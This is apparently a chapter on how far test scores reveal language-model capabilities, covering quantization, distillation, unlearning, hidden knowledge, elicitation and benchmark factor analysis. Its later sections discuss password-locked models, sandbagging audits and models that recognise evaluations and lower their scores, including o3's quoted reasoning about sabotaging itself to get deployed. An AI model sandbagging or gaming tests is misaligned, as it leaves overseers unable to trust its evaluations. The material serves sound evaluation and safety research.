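A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so rounding errors have more chance to build up. Liu, Sun and colleagues (*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, 2025) tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Eight-bit quantization had almost no effect on scores, and quantizing only the weights to four bits lowered them slightly. At three bits, the best method lowered the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model by about 3 points and that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by more than 10.

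The losses were largest on the hardest tests. When the researchers stored the 32-billion-parameter model's weights and working numbers in four bits, it lost 4.2 points on AIME (an American mathematics competition), 1.4 on the easier MATH-500 and none on GSM8K (primary-school word problems). *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports a larger contrast, with three-bit quantisation lowering a Qwen model's GSM8K score from 91.1 to 90.1 and its AIME score from 45.6 to 30.0. An evaluator who tested this model only on GSM8K would have missed the one-third drop in its AIME score.

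*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) also reports how many tokens each model wrote while reasoning, and how two Qwen3 models performed on tasks that take several rounds of tool use. The table combines the paper's results for one quantisation method. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Bits per weight | Average of six reasoning benchmarks | Change in length of reasoning | Multi-round tool use |
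|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 72.5 | – | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 71.6 | +12.0% | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 67.1 | +48.7% | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16 | 74.8 | – | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4 | 74.6 | +3.7% | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 | 74.7 | +19.0% | 47.3 |

The bottom row is a clear case of a calibration failing. The 3-bit copy of Qwen3-30B matches the original almost exactly on the benchmarks but is 8.6 points worse at using tools. An evaluator who had fitted tool use to benchmark scores on 16-bit models would expect no difference in tool use. The study used at most 100 questions per benchmark, so the benchmark average could hide a fall of a few points, but probably not one of 8.6 points.

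Some of the gap may come from the test's limit on reasoning length. Each model could write at most 4,096 tokens of reasoning per step in the tool tasks, and this limit lowers a copy's score more if the copy needs more tokens to reach the same answer. Such a copy would have kept more of its capability than its tool-use score suggests, but it would still do worse for any user who imposes a similar limit.

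Liu, Sun and colleagues found that mild quantisation didn't make models write more. This seems to conflict with the other study, but the two studies tested different models, and an increase of 3.7% would hardly show on the charts from Liu, Sun and colleagues. Both studies found longer reasoning under aggressive quantisation. Much of the extra text seems to be repetition. Lian and colleagues describe steps that restate or recheck earlier ones without making the answer more accurate.

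Even knowing the number of bits, an evaluator can't tell how much a model has changed. The quantisation method in the table uses sample text to decide how to round the weights. When Lian and colleagues replaced Wikipedia text with worked mathematics, the average accuracy of the 3-bit Qwen3-4B rose from 28% to 65%, and its reasoning shrank from 30,000 tokens to 12,000. The table uses the version made with mathematics.

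Signs of damage are easier to see at two bits. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) gave 40 maths problems to a 4-bit and a 2-bit copy of Qwen3-30B. The 4-bit copy solved 26 and the 2-bit copy solved 20. The 2-bit copy wrote words such as "wait" and "alternatively" 32 times per thousand tokens, compared with 12 for the 4-bit copy, and reached the output limit on 40% of the problems instead of 25%. With the lookup tables it needs, the "2-bit" copy actually takes up 7.23 bits per weight. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy at two bits tended to fall more when looping increased more, with correlations of −0.85 and −0.88. An evaluator who can read the reasoning may therefore notice damage that a test has missed, though these correlations come from much heavier compression than most users would choose.

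### Students that imitate a teacher

A distilled model, or student, learns to write like its teacher without access to the teacher's weights or, usually, its training data. People who judge the student by its answers may therefore credit it with abilities that only the teacher has.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT. They used up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 paid raters compared replies to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written which. They judged about 70% of the best imitation model's replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

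On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the students did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data didn't help, but a larger starting model did. In one example, both ChatGPT and a student explained how one machine-learning method improves on another. The student's answer had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong.

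Raters' approval had been a reasonable proxy for ability while confident, well-organised answers came mostly from models that knew the subject. Imitation taught the student models to write such answers without the knowledge. In the score model used earlier, imitation raised the intercept for raters' judgements but did not change ability. Most raters would have struggled to notice because they had neither the expertise nor the time to check facts. The researchers had also removed programming questions because raters couldn't review them reliably.

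Benchmarks can mislead in the same way if the imitation is narrow enough. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a student model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to factual questions in the style of one benchmark, its score on that benchmark rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. The student did get better at questions of that kind, but an evaluator who used the benchmark as a proxy for general ability would expect it to improve at other tasks too. The results from students trained on broad conversations give little reason to expect that.

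The 2023 result doesn't apply to all distillation. DeepSeek later trained a family of Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 selected outputs of its reasoning model R1. In tests by Liu, Sun and colleagues, the uncompressed 32-billion-parameter student solved 62% of 120 AIME problems, which a model can't do just by copying its teacher's style. Gudibande and colleagues had argued that broad imitation would need far more data and much better data. The tests of the DeepSeek students cover mathematics, science and programming, the usual strengths of reasoning models, so high scores don't show that a student shares its teacher's abilities in other fields.

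### Unlearned and never learned

*Unlearning* is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge or abilities, such as knowledge useful for building weapons, while keeping the rest. The natural evidence that it worked is that the model now fails questions on the subject. It would be better evidence if the model behaved exactly like one that had never learned the subject.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built that ideal case. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's predictions on both languages until the two models' predictions nearly matched. For comparison, they trained a randomly initialised model to imitate the oracle in the same way.

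All three models now gave nearly the same outputs. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned each of them on Korean. The model that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the oracle did, while the new model learned it at about the oracle's speed. They got the same result with arithmetic, where they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

The experiment exposes a serious weakness in behavioural evidence because it matched the models' behaviour more closely than any evaluator could check in practice. An evaluator might ask a model a few thousand questions, whereas the researchers matched whole probability distributions, and a difference in the weights still remained. The imitation had suppressed the model's Korean without removing whatever made it easy to recover.

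Two things limit the conclusion. The outputs were only nearly identical, and the researchers matched them on particular collections of text, so a more sensitive test might have found a trace of Korean before the fine-tuning. The language models also had just 100 million parameters, and half of their training text was in the language to be forgotten. Dangerous knowledge would be a tiny part of a large model's training data and might be easier or harder to suppress.

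It is also debatable whether the suppressed model could still "do" Korean. Before the fine-tuning it was as bad at Korean as the oracle, and learning a language quickly is different from knowing it. The answer depends on how much extra training counts as reasonable elicitation, a question that also made it hard to separate latent abilities from absent ones. The distinction matters less for misuse, because anyone who has the weights can recover an ability that a little fine-tuning brings back.

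Learning speed is informative only in comparison with a model that never had the ability. Lee and colleagues trained such a model, but an evaluator of a released model usually doesn't have one and so can't tell whether the released model learns suspiciously fast. The evaluator may know the model's history, however, and in these experiments the history predicted learning speed when the outputs could not. If a model descends from one that had an ability, a failed test is weaker evidence that the ability is absent than the same failure would be for a model trained without it.

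If imitation transfers only what shows in a model's outputs, distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network may leave behind capabilities that unlearning only suppressed. This limitation of distillation disappointed people who wanted to copy ChatGPT cheaply, but it is useful here. Lee and colleagues tried this approach with three standard unlearning methods, and in each case the distilled model relearned more slowly than the unlearned one. In some cases it was nearly as slow as a model trained without the data to be unlearned.

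Training a fresh network takes a lot of computing power. A compromise is to partly scramble the unlearned model's weights and then repair them by distillation. At the strongest setting, the resulting model was as resistant to relearning as one retrained from scratch on filtered data, and it took 60 to 80% of the computing power to produce.

### Same output, different internals

The unlearning models differed internally because they had different histories. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar and colleagues make the more general claim that ordinary training tends to produce badly organised networks even when the outputs are right. They call this a *fractured entangled representation*. "Fractured" means the network handles what should be one piece of information in several separate, redundant pieces. "Entangled" means these pieces interfere with one another,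 so behaviours that should be independent affect each other.

Their evidence comes from small networks that generate images. Two networks can produce the same picture and be organised completely differently inside. Nobody can tell them apart from the picture alone, but the difference might show when somebody changes a weight or trains the network on something new. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), which takes up the hypothesis, says that two representations can be equivalent in everything an observer records and still respond differently to an intervention. Lee and colleagues' fine-tuning was such an intervention.

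In language models too, the same outputs don't guarantee the same internals, whatever the size of the network. The earlier pair of 24-layer models, with equal perplexity but unequal maths scores, is consistent with this. It is much less certain that large language models are fractured and entangled, or that they are less able as a result. An image network has one small job, and a researcher can compare its whole output with the target, but a language model has to deal with an enormous variety of text, and no set of tests covers everything it might write.

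Kumar and colleagues use the phrase "representational optimism" for the belief that internal organisation improves as models grow. An optimist's best reply to them is that a network trained to produce a single image gains nothing from being well organised, whereas a model that learns thousands of tasks does better if it reuses the same parts. This is a good reason not to use image networks to estimate how common poor internal organisation is in language models. It doesn't show that the problem disappears with scale, because a model could reuse parts for common tasks and still be disorganised on rare ones.

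Quantisation is a rough way to test the question, because it disturbs all the weights slightly. At three bits, Liu, Sun and colleagues found that a distilled 32-billion-parameter model lost 10 points on AIME, while QwQ-32B, a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning, lost 15. They speculate that the distilled model's representations are more modular and therefore sturdier. But they didn't examine the representations, and the two models may differ in other ways. A better test would alter one ability in a language model and measure the effect on others that should be unrelated.

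## Abilities that test scores do not show

The model that had unlearned Korean scored like one that had never known it, but it relearned the language much faster. Ordinary training can also leave a model with abilities that its scores don't show, even when no one is trying to hide them. So if the eleventh model gets a low exam score, the evaluator has to ask whether it lacks the ability or whether the exam failed to elicit it.

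### Learning before the loss falls

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained small transformers on ten problems with known algorithms, such as adding binary numbers and finding the shortest path through a graph. On six of the ten, the loss barely fell over a wide range of training compute, then dropped steeply. Anyone watching only the loss during the flat stretch would have concluded that the extra compute was achieving almost nothing.

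To find out whether the models were learning anything in that stretch, the researchers looked inside them for the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would need. In binary addition, one of these is the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when a column overflows. They used linear probes, the simple classifiers that other researchers had trained on the internal numbers of models with equal loss. If $h$ is the list of numbers at one layer and position, a probe for a yes-or-no quantity computes

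$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The researchers froze the model, fitted $w$ and $b$ on 10,000 examples with known carries, and tested the probe on 1,000 new ones. They also fitted probes to an otherwise identical network with random weights. This comparison matters because any network given the problem contains its digits, and a probe might compute some of the carries from those digits by itself.

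The probes began to beat the random baseline while the loss was still nearly flat. Naidu and colleagues call the features they found *quiet features*. The carries for the first few digits of the answer appeared before those for later digits.

A model can learn to compute the carry in binary addition and still predict no better. Each digit of the sum depends on three bits, the two digits in its column and the carry, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If the model uses the carry and only one of the column's digits, the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its loss on that digit of the sum is therefore $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the same as if it used none of the three bits. Once it uses all three, the loss can fall to almost zero. Naidu and colleagues suggest an all-or-nothing explanation of this kind.

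They then removed features from trained models to see whether the models relied on them. The edit is

$$h^* = h - \frac{w \cdot h + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

which is the smallest change that leaves the probe at exactly 50%. Suppose $h = (3, 4)$, $w = (1, 1)$ and $b = -1$. Then $w \cdot h + b = 6$ and $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 2$, so the edit subtracts 3 from each number. The result is $(0, 1)$, for which the probe's sum is zero.

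Removing the carry from a model that added 16-bit numbers raised its loss from less than a billionth to 0.031, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. In a model that explored graphs, removing the list of points still to visit raised the loss from 0.001 to 0.128, compared with 0.005 for a random direction.

The increase for addition is less dramatic than it looks, because a loss of 0.031 still means the model gave the right token a typical probability of about 97%. Because the edited models had already learned their tasks, the experiment shows that a finished model uses the carry, but not that a model on the plateau did. Many quiet features again became harder to detect at the largest compute budgets, possibly because those models represented the same thing in another way.

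In Naidu and colleagues' models, some parts worked before the whole did. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, describe a later stage, when the ability is complete but an ordinary request fails to trigger it. They trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the training data did not include. Some of the five runs succeeded nearly every time after about 8,000 training steps, and others didn't succeed at all.

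Two other methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. One shifted the network's internal numbers towards "blue" while it was drawing, and the other asked for a purer blue than the circles had in training. Both methods failed before that point and began to work at about the same time, which suggests that the first was not simply painting the circle blue itself. The researchers also took the part of a finished network that reads the request and put it into earlier copies. Ordinary requests then succeeded from about the same point. The later training therefore seems to have mainly taught the network to connect requests with something it could already do.

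One model was trained on photographs of faces that included no women in hats. It never learned to draw them on request in two million training steps, but an internal adjustment made it do so. The models tested were small generators with simple concepts. Park and colleagues hypothesize that the finding extends to large models.

### Knowledge a model does not express

Finished language models may also fail to give answers that they have stored. To measure this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, needed a definition of knowledge that didn't depend on one particular reply. They take a question $q$, pair every correct answer $a$ with every plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and compute the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

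$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, \tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big]$$

$\Omega$ is the set of pairs and $S$ is a method for getting scores from the model. *External* methods use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while *internal* methods can use the values inside the model. A model has *hidden knowledge* if some internal method gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external method.

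One of the questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The scores come from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is right | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
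| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would answer "BMW" about three times in four. Asking it to check each answer helps, but "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" get the same score. The probe scores both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

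Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and used another language model to mark them. The probe beat the best external method for every model and type of question, by a relative average of 40%. A gap of that size would mean, for example, that the probe put 70% of pairs in the right order when the external method managed 50%. For 9% of questions, the model never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added it to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

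The comparison somewhat favours the probe. The researchers trained it on marked answers to other questions from the same data, whereas the external methods had no training, so some of the gap may come from what the probe learned about such questions. Their definition also requires the internal method to beat every possible external one, but they tested only three.

Even taken at face value, the result is closer to recognising a name than to recalling it. Someone who can't recall a novel's author may still pick the name from a list. Whether that counts as knowing the author depends on what the knowledge is for, and a user who asks the model will usually get "BMW".

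The gap varies widely from model to model, which is a bigger problem for the evaluator. It was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, although the models are similar in size, so she can't correct for unexpressed knowledge by adding a fixed allowance to every score. A new model might also express more of what it has stored, which would raise its score without any increase in knowledge.

### Why a score is a lower bound

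Evaluators can often raise a low score without changing the model, most simply by changing the prompt, for example by adding worked examples or asking for the reasoning first. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A test whose prompts included such an introduction would have understated what those models could do.

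Evaluators can also let the model try repeatedly. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has probability $p = 0.02$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in $k = 100$ attempts. In programming, an automatic test can often pick out the attempt that works. Without such a check, the right answer may be among the attempts but impossible to identify. On Gekhman and colleagues' questions, the models' most probable answers were right 21% of the time. In 1,000 attempts per question, the models produced at least one right answer to 44% of the questions, but choosing the most common answer raised accuracy only to 22%. Counting any success among many attempts also rewards guessing, since ten random guesses at a question with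 four options include the right one 94% of the time. A score that does this therefore needs a realistic way of choosing between the attempts.

Fine-tuning on examples of the task usually improves performance more than a better prompt does, but it again becomes hard to tell whether the training uncovered a skill or added one. Greenblatt and colleagues use a narrower definition of capability than the one used here. For them, a model *possesses* a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the ability itself, as a prompt containing a French dictionary would in a test of translating French words.

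Let $E$ be all the conditions an evaluator could reasonably arrange, $E_{\text{tried}}$ the ones she has tried, and $s(e)$ the model's expected score under condition $e$. Then

$$\max_{e \in E_{\text{tried}}} s(e) \;\le\; \max_{e \in E} s(e)$$

The best score an evaluator has obtained from a model is a lower bound on the model's capability on the test, because further attempts can only raise that score. One reliable success under fair conditions shows that the model has an ability, but no number of failures proves that it lacks the ability, since the evaluator may not have found the right prompt.

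A test score is a lower bound on ability only if the model earned it without exploiting flaws in the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models exploit loopholes in evaluations more often than they used to. A score obtained that way may exceed the model's ability. The bound also applies only to the test itself. An exam score of 65 shows that the model can score at least 65 on that exam, but if practice on similar papers inflated the result, it does not establish a minimum number of software faults the model can repair.

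### Deliberately hidden abilities

To measure how far a test score understates a model's capability, researchers need a model whose capability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training each one to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. An evaluator without the password sees only the weak answers, while the researchers can use the password to check the hidden ability. They then tried to recover that ability without the password.

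Fine-tuning worked well with good demonstrations. A single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and competition maths, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked did little.

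Weak demonstrations from an older 7-billion-parameter model often left accuracy well below the true level, however many the researchers used. This is a problem for evaluators who suspect a model can do something that no available expert can demonstrate. Reinforcement learning requires only someone to mark the answers, and it usually recovered programming ability. It did worse in maths when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model then gave too few right answers to reward.

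Greenblatt and colleagues caution that a password lock may be easier to undo than whatever hides abilities in ordinary models. They had trained their models to do well on the task just before locking them, and other researchers have found that fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes. When they trained tiny models that were locked from the start, unlocking them took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount.

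Later results are less consistent. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) tested eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The method compares a few pairs of examples to find a direction in a model's activations that tracks whether it is underperforming. It then sets the model's position along that direction to match honest answers. This recovered 94% to 101% of the performance gap, about as much as fine-tuning, without changing the weights. Accuracy stayed low until the position crossed a threshold, then rose abruptly.

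*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), by contrast, found that fine-tuning recovered little of the hidden ability in two locked Mistral models. It also tested "circuit-broken" versions, whose makers had disrupted the internal representations the task relies on. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Locked, base model | Locked, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
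|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| The paper's own changes to groups of attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the locked models, putting five examples in the prompt worked about as well as any other method in the table, but on the circuit-broken models it fell far short of the best method. Fine-tuning all the weights of the locked base model gave very different results from one trial to the next, so a single run could have badly misled an evaluator. These results show that fine-tuning can fail even on the kind of model that seemed easy to unlock, though they don't overturn the 2024 findings, because the models, data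 and locks differ.

Which method works depends on how the ability was hidden, which an evaluator usually doesn't know. Le and colleagues found this too. A direction fitted on school science questions also released withheld knowledge of hazardous subjects, but the direction for underperformance differed depending on whether it came from prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It is therefore sensible to try several methods and keep the highest score.

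Deliberate underperformance on a test is called *sandbagging*. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute in which one team prepared a mixture of ordinary and underperforming models and another tried to tell them apart. The second team misclassified most of the models, both before and after it was allowed to train them. Reading transcripts and varying the prompt didn't reliably distinguish a model that was imitating a weaker one from a model that was actually weak.

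Training on questions like those in the test restored the underperforming models' scores, with as little as one correct demonstration. But it sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too, so a jump after training doesn't prove concealment. This doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants to estimate capability, because the higher score is the better estimate whatever the reason for the jump. Taylor and colleagues also expect that models that underperform because of their own goals could be harder to restore to full performance than models trained to underperform.

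### When a model recognises a test

A password is an artificial trigger, but signs of a test could serve the same purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. OpenAI's o3 model wrote "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?" in its reasoning during one such test.

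These experiments show that models can lower their scores when given a reason to. The experiments are weaker evidence about routine testing, where nobody mentions restrictions. Recognising a test doesn't by itself lower a score, and some models might work harder if they recognise one.

Still, a fairly small chance of underperformance can weaken a low score a good deal. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the model has a dangerous ability, and $q$ the chance that a model with the ability scores low anyway. If a model without it always scores low, then

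$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{low score}) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)}$$

Starting from even odds that the model has the ability, a low score reduces the probability to about 5% if $q = 0.05$, but only to 23% if $q = 0.3$. If the model scores low because it recognises the test, it will probably recognise the next one too, so ten low scores may provide little more evidence than one.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains why it matters whether a model recognises a test from the task or from its surroundings. A request for help with something very dangerous may look like a test even in real use. If it arouses the same suspicion there, the test still predicts what the model would do. Implausible file names in a fake company are a worse problem, because the model won't see them in real use and may behave differently without them.

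More realistic test conditions seem to make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared traditional tests of GPT-5.2 with real traffic and with simulations of that traffic. The traditional tests produced much higher rates of evaluation awareness on three measures, while the rates in the simulations were within 2.6 times those in real use. In the capability tests, the researchers found no cases where the model wrote that somebody was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

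That last result is mildly reassuring for people who rely on capability scores, but it covers only what the model writes down. A model that reasons in numerical states could recognise a test without showing this in its text. The same check would then be weaker evidence for a new design than for GPT-5.2, even if both models passed.

### Reading the internals

Because prompts can miss abilities and models may react to being tested, researchers may try to measure abilities inside the network instead. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier wave of this work, mostly between 2016 and 2019, in which researchers used probes to extract grammatical categories, sentence length and much else. They warn against concluding too much from the mere presence of information in a network.

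A strong player could work out the best next move from a photograph of a chessboard, but the photograph can't play chess. Like the strong player, a probe that is too powerful could work out the answer itself. Linear probes reduce this risk because they can only add up weighted numbers, and comparison with a random network reduces it further. A good result then shows that training has put the information into a form that is easy to read, though the model may still not use it.

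Naidu and colleagues' experiments may contain an example. In models that added 16-bit numbers, their probes could read the next digit of the first number, but removing that feature left the loss unchanged. Removing the same feature from models that added 32-bit numbers raised the loss to 0.79, which is worse than guessing every bit. Perhaps the smaller task let the model get the digit in another way. Or the model may have kept a second copy that the edit missed, in which case the removal test failed to detect something the model was using.

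An intervention that makes the behaviour appear is better evidence. Park and colleagues adjusted a network's internal numbers and it produced small blue circles, which showed that the network had the ability to make them as well as the information. Le and colleagues showed the same kind of thing with the direction they used to unlock their models. But these interventions are forms of elicitation, so they have the same limit. If an adjustment fails, the evaluator may just have picked the wrong one.

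A probe can also help a model use what it has stored. When Gekhman and colleagues used theirs to select from 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the samples, so most of the possible gain was lost because the models never generated the answers the probe would have selected.

Probes for underperformance have a mixed record. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, probes trained to detect deception correctly flagged one underperforming model on many tasks, doing better than the other methods available at that stage. But the probes also raised false alarms over harmless habits that the first team had trained into its models, such as using too many double negatives.

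Probing is hardest to apply to the abilities evaluators most need to measure. Naidu and colleagues knew to look for carries because the algorithm for addition is well known, but nobody has a list of the intermediate results a model needs to repair software or design a pathogen. The values of $w$ and $b$ also apply to only one set of weights, so the evaluator would have to fit new probes with new labelled examples for her eleventh model. A different architecture may store the same information at another layer or in a form that no weighted sum can read. Barez and colleagues list transferring such methods beyond transformers among the field's open problems. Even if a probe reads carries with 90% accuracy, the evaluator can't tell from that figure how many sums the model will get right. She would have to test models on sums to find out, so a probe needs calibration just as an exam does.

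## Comparisons across released models: indices, factors and time horizons

Fitting a probe requires access to a model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely have, but they can use published scores. Hundreds of models have been tested on some of the same benchmarks, so researchers can check across all of them whether results on some tests predict results on others.

### A few factors behind many benchmarks

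Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on one benchmark and 30, 50 and 70 on another. One number per model is enough to reproduce both sets of scores. Real scores rarely fit this pattern exactly, so researchers use *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on.

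Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 base models (models not trained to follow instructions) from 21 families. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation and was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second gave most weight to maths and programming, and the third mainly to programming. The three together captured about 97% of the variation.

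They then treated the components as a model's capabilities and used them to predict its results on other tasks. If $S_m$ is the list of three numbers for model $m$,

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f \qquad B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^{\top} S_m \qquad \ln\frac{E_m}{1-E_m} \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

Here $C_m$ is training compute, $B_{i,m}$ the model's error rate on benchmark $i$, and $E_m$ its error rate on the task to be predicted. The other letters are fitted constants.

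The subscript $f$ stands for the model's family and appears only in the first equation. One family might need ten times as much compute as another to reach a given capability $S_m$. But the equations assume measurement invariance, so two models with the same $S_m$ have the same predicted results on everything, whatever their design.

The predictions did well in Ruan and colleagues' tests. The researchers fitted the relation to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted how the other 30 would do on tasks such as unscrambling words. Earlier researchers had called these tasks *emergent* because larger models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. The predictions were much more accurate than those based on training compute. Ruan and colleagues also registered their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the far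 larger Llama 3.1 405B. This second test is better evidence than the first, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that didn't exist yet.

The result for agents is weaker. Ruan and colleagues report that ordinary benchmarks precisely predict GPT-4's performance on tasks that need many rounds of action, but the test set contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one collection of tasks and only GPT-4 for the other.

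All these tests separate models by strength rather than by design. The 77 models included some with unusual training, such as the StarCoder models trained on code, but these were in the analysis from the start. The closest thing to a structural change is the paper's chain-of-thought experiment, in which the researchers fitted one curve for models that answered maths problems directly and another for models that wrote out their working. General knowledge and programming benchmarks had more weight in the second curve. So even in the study most favourable to a universal relation, a change in how the models ran required a second calibration.

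### Ability or size

Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so the first component might simply be an indirect measure of size. Kearns (2025) examined this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, using 4,395 open models and 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks.

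An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation shared by the 19 groups. A curve based on the logarithm of parameter count explained about 47% of the variation between models on this factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for size and that a "general ability" found by earlier researchers probably is too.

The factor's correlation with model size can't show whether the factor is size or ability. If training a larger model makes it more able, a good measure of ability will correlate with size. More than half of the variation in the factor is also unrelated to size. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between groups of questions fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

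The thesis proposes a model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence scores. It has three large factors instead of one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. Adding size improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity, but the single dominant factor had already disappeared before Kearns added it. A version that only replaced straight lines with S-shaped curves split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have come largely from fitting straight lines to curved data.

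Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one group of questions at a time, fitting to the weaker 80% of results and predicting the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new model, 1.47 for the method of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two isn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from one group of questions about sequences of events. The sample is also less varied than one would expect from 4,395 models. Other researchers who analysed an earlier version of the same leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-copies.

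For an evaluator with a new architecture, the more useful finding is that size alone predicts capability poorly. Size also means different things in different architectures. A formula that takes size as an input needs a rule for counting the idle experts in a mixture-of-experts model and the repeated layers in a looped model, and a rule that suits one design may mislead for another.

### Joining benchmarks with few models in common

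Factor analysis needs a nearly complete table of scores, but most tables have large gaps. Old models have no scores on the newest benchmarks, and developers stop running the easy ones on new models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works with incomplete tables, and the research organisation Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The paper's table covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contains only 1,324 scores, so about four-fifths of the cells are empty.

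They give each model a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and fit

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. This is nearly the item-response curve from psychometrics, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

A small invented table shows how the method can compare models that have no test in common. Assume both slopes are 1.

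| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| X | 27% | – |
| Y | 73% | 27% |
| Z | – | 73% |

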